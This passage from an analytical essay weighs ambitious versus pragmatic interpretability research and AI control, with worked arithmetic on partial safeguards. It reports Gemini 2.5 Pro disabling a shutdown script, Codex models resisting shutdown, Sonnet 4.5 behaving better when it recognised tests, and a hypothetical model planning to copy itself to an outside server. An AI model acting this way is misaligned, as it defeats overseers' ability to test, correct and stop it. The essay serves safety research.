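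Another reader defended the ambitious programme for what it could achieve at best. Cruder tools detect a warning signal, and the more developers act on that signal, the more they encourage models that don't produce it. Deep understanding might let developers find the cause of a problem and fix it. This reader would call a line of research promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort and a lot of AI labour, which is a reasonable standard if ten years are available. Gao himself accepts that the goal may be impossible, but calls it a big bet with a payoff that is hard to beat.

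### What DeepMind's team stopped doing

Neel Nanda once shared Gao's ambition. Robert Wiblin reports in his introduction to a podcast interview with Nanda that he now considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead". Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced a pragmatic turn in December 2025, partly in response to its own record.

The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and judged them by how accurately they reconstructed activations using few features. The scores improved, but nobody could say what a smaller, nonzero error meant for understanding a model. Smith and his colleagues write that they learned little about this in the first six months. They learned much more from practical tests, such as the comparison in which simple probes beat SAEs, and made SAEs a lower priority.

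They now tie each project to a "North Star", a goal that would help with advanced AI, and to a proxy task that measures progress towards it on a current model. If the goal is to stop models from acting differently when tested, the proxy task might be to find a current model that does so and suppress the behaviour. Success on a good proxy task would convince the researchers that they had made progress. A lie-detection benchmark would not meet this requirement if a detector could pass it by catching only models that write "I should lie now". The team still welcomes projects driven by curiosity, but tries to limit them to about two weeks before requiring a task that tests the insight.

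Their leading example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. When researchers subtracted a direction that represented being in a test, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. They had repaired a broken test while understanding very little of the model. However, the direction might also have represented ideas about misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could itself have caused some of the increase. Smith and his colleagues don't think this happened with Sonnet 4.5, but they consider it important to check.

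The team also tries the simplest method first, even if that means never looking inside the model. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems on a computer due to shut down before the model finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after the instruction "please let us shut you down". The researchers read its written reasoning and found that what looked like self-preservation was confusion over two instructions it could not both follow. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied, and they ended the investigation there. Their explanation may not cover every model, because the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown despite the clearer instruction.

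The change came partly because models had become more interesting to study. They now recognise tests and exploit flaws in their rewards, so researchers no longer have to imagine such behaviour. Another reason was that the older tools suit short computations. A companion post from Google DeepMind explains that a model with about 50 layers can take roughly 100 sequential steps to produce one token, but about 100,000 over 1,000 tokens of written reasoning. A graph of how the model produced its last token may show only that it copied an answer it had worked out much earlier.

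### An easier problem

In the same post, Google DeepMind describes its new aim as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". If a model inserted a security flaw into important code, for example, researchers would try to find out whether it was scheming or merely confused. They would need evidence about that one act, but wouldn't have to show that the model has no harmful aim anywhere. The team admits in a footnote that this is an easier problem, and that solving it doesn't tell developers what to do about a model that seems aligned but could be deceiving them.

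The need premise is about exactly that model. The pragmatic programme is therefore an alternative to the main route. The team has decided that the main route is not worth most of its effort, and it works on other ways a model's internals can help. In its list of objections, the team addresses whether it is just giving up. It answers "Maybe?" for complete reverse engineering and no for making advanced AI go well. It still wants ambitious work to continue as one bet among many, and its members disagree about how much of the field should pursue open-ended science.

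Critics doubt that the two kinds of work can coexist so easily. A 2026 essay, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that once researchers measure understanding and task performance separately, work on task performance displaces work on understanding. It cites natural language autoencoders as a tool that fails on both measures, because nobody can trace an explanation to the part of the activation that produced it, and the explanation may be invented.

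The danger is real, but estimates of the number of researchers give no sign that it has happened. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work in the pragmatic style, while Wiblin puts the whole of mechanistic interpretability at hundreds of people. Research without a safety task in mind has also produced useful results. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* points out that the discovery of induction heads, attention components that help a model continue a repeated pattern, led to better designs for a different kind of language model. That is an advance in capabilities, however, so it wouldn't matter much to a team whose priority is safety.

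A more serious objection is that simple methods may work only because current models are simple. Researchers can sometimes get a model to reveal a secret by writing the first words of its answer, such as "My secret plan is", and letting it continue. One commenter expected this to fail as models became more capable and learned to notice the trick. Proxy tasks on today's models would then favour the methods that will stop working first. The commenter suggested training test models to recognise such tricks and seeing which methods still work. Nanda was open to models built to test one specific expectation of this kind, but he preferred to study problems that real models already have.

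### Shlegeris on control and persuasion

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research welcomed Nanda's 2025 criticism of relying on interpretability, and said the field's emphasis on it had dismayed him for years. He works on control, which aims to prevent a model from doing serious harm even if it is scheming. He thinks it fairly likely that the models most in need of control will reason in a form people can't read, so Redwood has mostly assumed in its control research that it can't monitor a model's reasoning.

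On priorities, Shlegeris argues that finding a deceptive model is only one of a developer's problems. The developer may also need to convince other people that the model is deceptive, or to get useful work safely out of a model it knows is scheming. He does not see how interpretability helps much with getting that work safely, and he is somewhat sceptical that non-behavioural evidence will convince anyone.

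Suppose a probe and an NLA both indicate that a company's best model intends to copy itself to an outside server. If the company withdrew the model, it would lose revenue and perhaps its lead. An executive who opposes withdrawal could ask whether the probe also responds to novels about escaping robots and how often the NLA makes things up, and both are fair questions. In *#14 Buck Shlegeris on AI control*, an episode of the podcast Consistently Candid, Shlegeris discussed why even a witnessed escape attempt might not persuade companies to withdraw a dangerous model. An intention inferred from a probe and an NLA would presumably be less persuasive than a witnessed attempt.

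The events of 2026 give him some support, since something OpenAI's agents had visibly done helped change Amodei's mind about slowing down. Google DeepMind argues the opposite for harder cases. Nobody needs to look inside a model that misbehaves constantly, but if a model misbehaves rarely and otherwise avoids detection, people may need rigorous evidence to tell malice from an occasional mistake, and interpretability can help provide it.

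These views are compatible when a model has done something bad that needs explaining. An internal finding can also show researchers where to look for bad behavior, since a team that finds a plan in a model's activations can build a situation in which the model might carry it out. Shlegeris's point matters most when the model never misbehaves in such tests. Interpretability is then the only source of evidence, and it is the kind of evidence least likely to persuade anyone with a reason to resist it.

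Another advantage of control, which Google DeepMind grants, is that a developer can measure how well it works without knowing what the model's features mean or how training shaped them. The developer has a capable model try its best to defeat the safeguards and counts how often it succeeds. If the safeguards include an interpretability tool, the developer can't measure the tool's contribution as robustly, because the result depends on the internals of the particular model.

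Control can't replace understanding everywhere, as the power-grid case shows, and it may also fail against a system much more intelligent than the people and models guarding it. One reader of the DeepMind posts argued that if there is too little time to finish the technical work, more researchers should consider policy and activism, which might gain more time.

### Robustness and leverage

A plan is robust if it does fairly well in many possible futures. It has leverage if it matters a lot in a few of them, even if it achieves little in the rest. The table sorts futures by whether powerful AI arrives before or after interpretability has had time to mature, and by whether enough research could make the internals of advanced models understandable.

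| Future | Full reverse engineering | Pragmatic interpretability | Effort mainly elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early AI, legible internals | Comes too late for the first dangerous models, though partial results may help | Finds and explains some misbehaviour in time | Limits the damage models can do, but misses problems that were readable |
| Early AI, illegible internals | Achieves almost nothing | Adds a few probes and steering checks, with many errors | Still works, since its safeguards don't require legible models |
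| Late AI, legible internals | Could justify trust in a model that nobody can contain | Improves many safeguards, but may stop short of a verdict that was within reach | Works until models outgrow the limits placed on them |
| Late AI, illegible internals | Shows after years of work that the goal is out of reach | Provides some useful monitors | Has time to strengthen controls and negotiate limits, but can't verify a model's aims |

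Full reverse engineering is a bet that AI will come late and have legible internals. Suppose, for illustration, that pragmatic work lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points in every future. Full reverse engineering lowers it by 10 points if AI comes late and internals are legible, and by nothing otherwise. Full reverse engineering then reduces the risk more on average if that future has a probability above 2/10, or 20%. Someone who gives late AI and legible internals a 50% chance each, and treats them as independent, gets 25% and should prefer full reverse engineering. If they lowered the chance of legible internals to 30%, they would get 15% and should prefer pragmatic work.

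Smith and his colleagues argue from both leverage and robustness. They are uncertain when powerful AI will arrive, but they put enough probability on two to five years that they especially value work that pays off in that time, because they consider those futures the most important ones to influence. When they choose what to study, they also look for "robustly useful settings", such as deception in models already in use, which look worthwhile from several points of view.

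The case for the bet also depends on how likely disaster is without it. Shah observed that people usually justify high-variance strategies by citing a high probability of doom. A researcher who stakes everything on deep understanding gives up the chance that more modest safeguards would have worked, so the gamble makes more sense when that chance is small. Gao's bet is therefore easier to defend for someone who is pessimistic about control and monitoring but optimistic about interpreting networks.

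It makes sense for the field to divide its researchers among the approaches, even if one looks best on average, because the tenth researcher on a neglected problem probably adds more than the three-hundredth on a crowded one. A developer with a finished model can also fund all three programmes, but it has to make decisions about that model using tools that already exist.

### What a partial safeguard adds

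For such a developer, interpretability can be worth having long before it can support a verdict. Suppose a company's other safeguards miss 10% of dangerous cases, and interpretability catches 30% of the cases they miss. The overall miss rate is then

0.10 × (1 − 0.30) = 0.07

or 7%. Out of 1,000 dangerous cases, 70 get through instead of 100.

The 30% has to be a share of the cases that the *other safeguards miss*. Suppose that out of 1,000 dangerous cases, the other safeguards miss 100, and a new tool used alone catches 300, or 30%. If the tool's failures are unrelated to those of the other safeguards, it catches about 30 of the 100 they miss. But the cases that one method misses are often hard for the next one too. For instance, a harmful habit that takes no deliberate thought could escape both a monitor of written reasoning and the Jacobian lens. If the tool caught only 5 of the 100 missed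 cases, the miss rate would fall from 10% to 9.5%, although the tool would still catch 30% of all dangerous cases when used alone. This is why Google DeepMind values interpretability as a "decorrelated" tool, meaning one that misses different cases from the rest.

A red team could stage dangerous acts and measure what share of those missed by the other safeguards trigger an interpretability alarm. If those safeguards miss 10% of the acts, the team would need to stage about 1,000 to get 100 misses. If 30 of those misses triggered an alarm, the 30% estimate would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way. The staged acts might also look different inside the model from real ones.

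The gain can turn into a loss if people trust the tool too much. One researcher with a background in neuroscience, replying to Nanda's 2025 essay, worried that developers would believe their interpretability methods caught everything and make decisions on that basis. In the example, the company might feel safe enough to cut back on human review. If the other safeguards then miss 15% of dangerous cases, the overall miss rate is 0.15 × 0.70, or 10.5%, which is worse than the 10% before the company had the tool. The benefit disappears once the other safeguards miss about 14.3% of dangerous cases. With the shared blind spots, that threshold falls to about 10.5%, so even a small cut in human review would cancel the benefit.

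Confidence can also lead a company to give its model more tasks and wider access. If this raises the number of dangerous cases from 1,000 to 1,500 while the miss rate falls from 10% to 7%, 105 cases get through instead of 100, even though each safeguard works as well as before.

If the budget for the interpretability tool could instead have paid for enough reviewers to cut the original miss rate from 10% to 6%, the company made the wrong purchase, even if the tool works as advertised. This is the strongest form of the argument for putting effort elsewhere.

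A company can guard against false confidence by deciding how much human review to require and what the model is permitted to do before anyone sees an interpretability result, as if the tool did not exist. A clean result would then be extra reassurance, and an alarm would still be a reason to stop. The firm with the power grid can't do this because it has no other safeguard.
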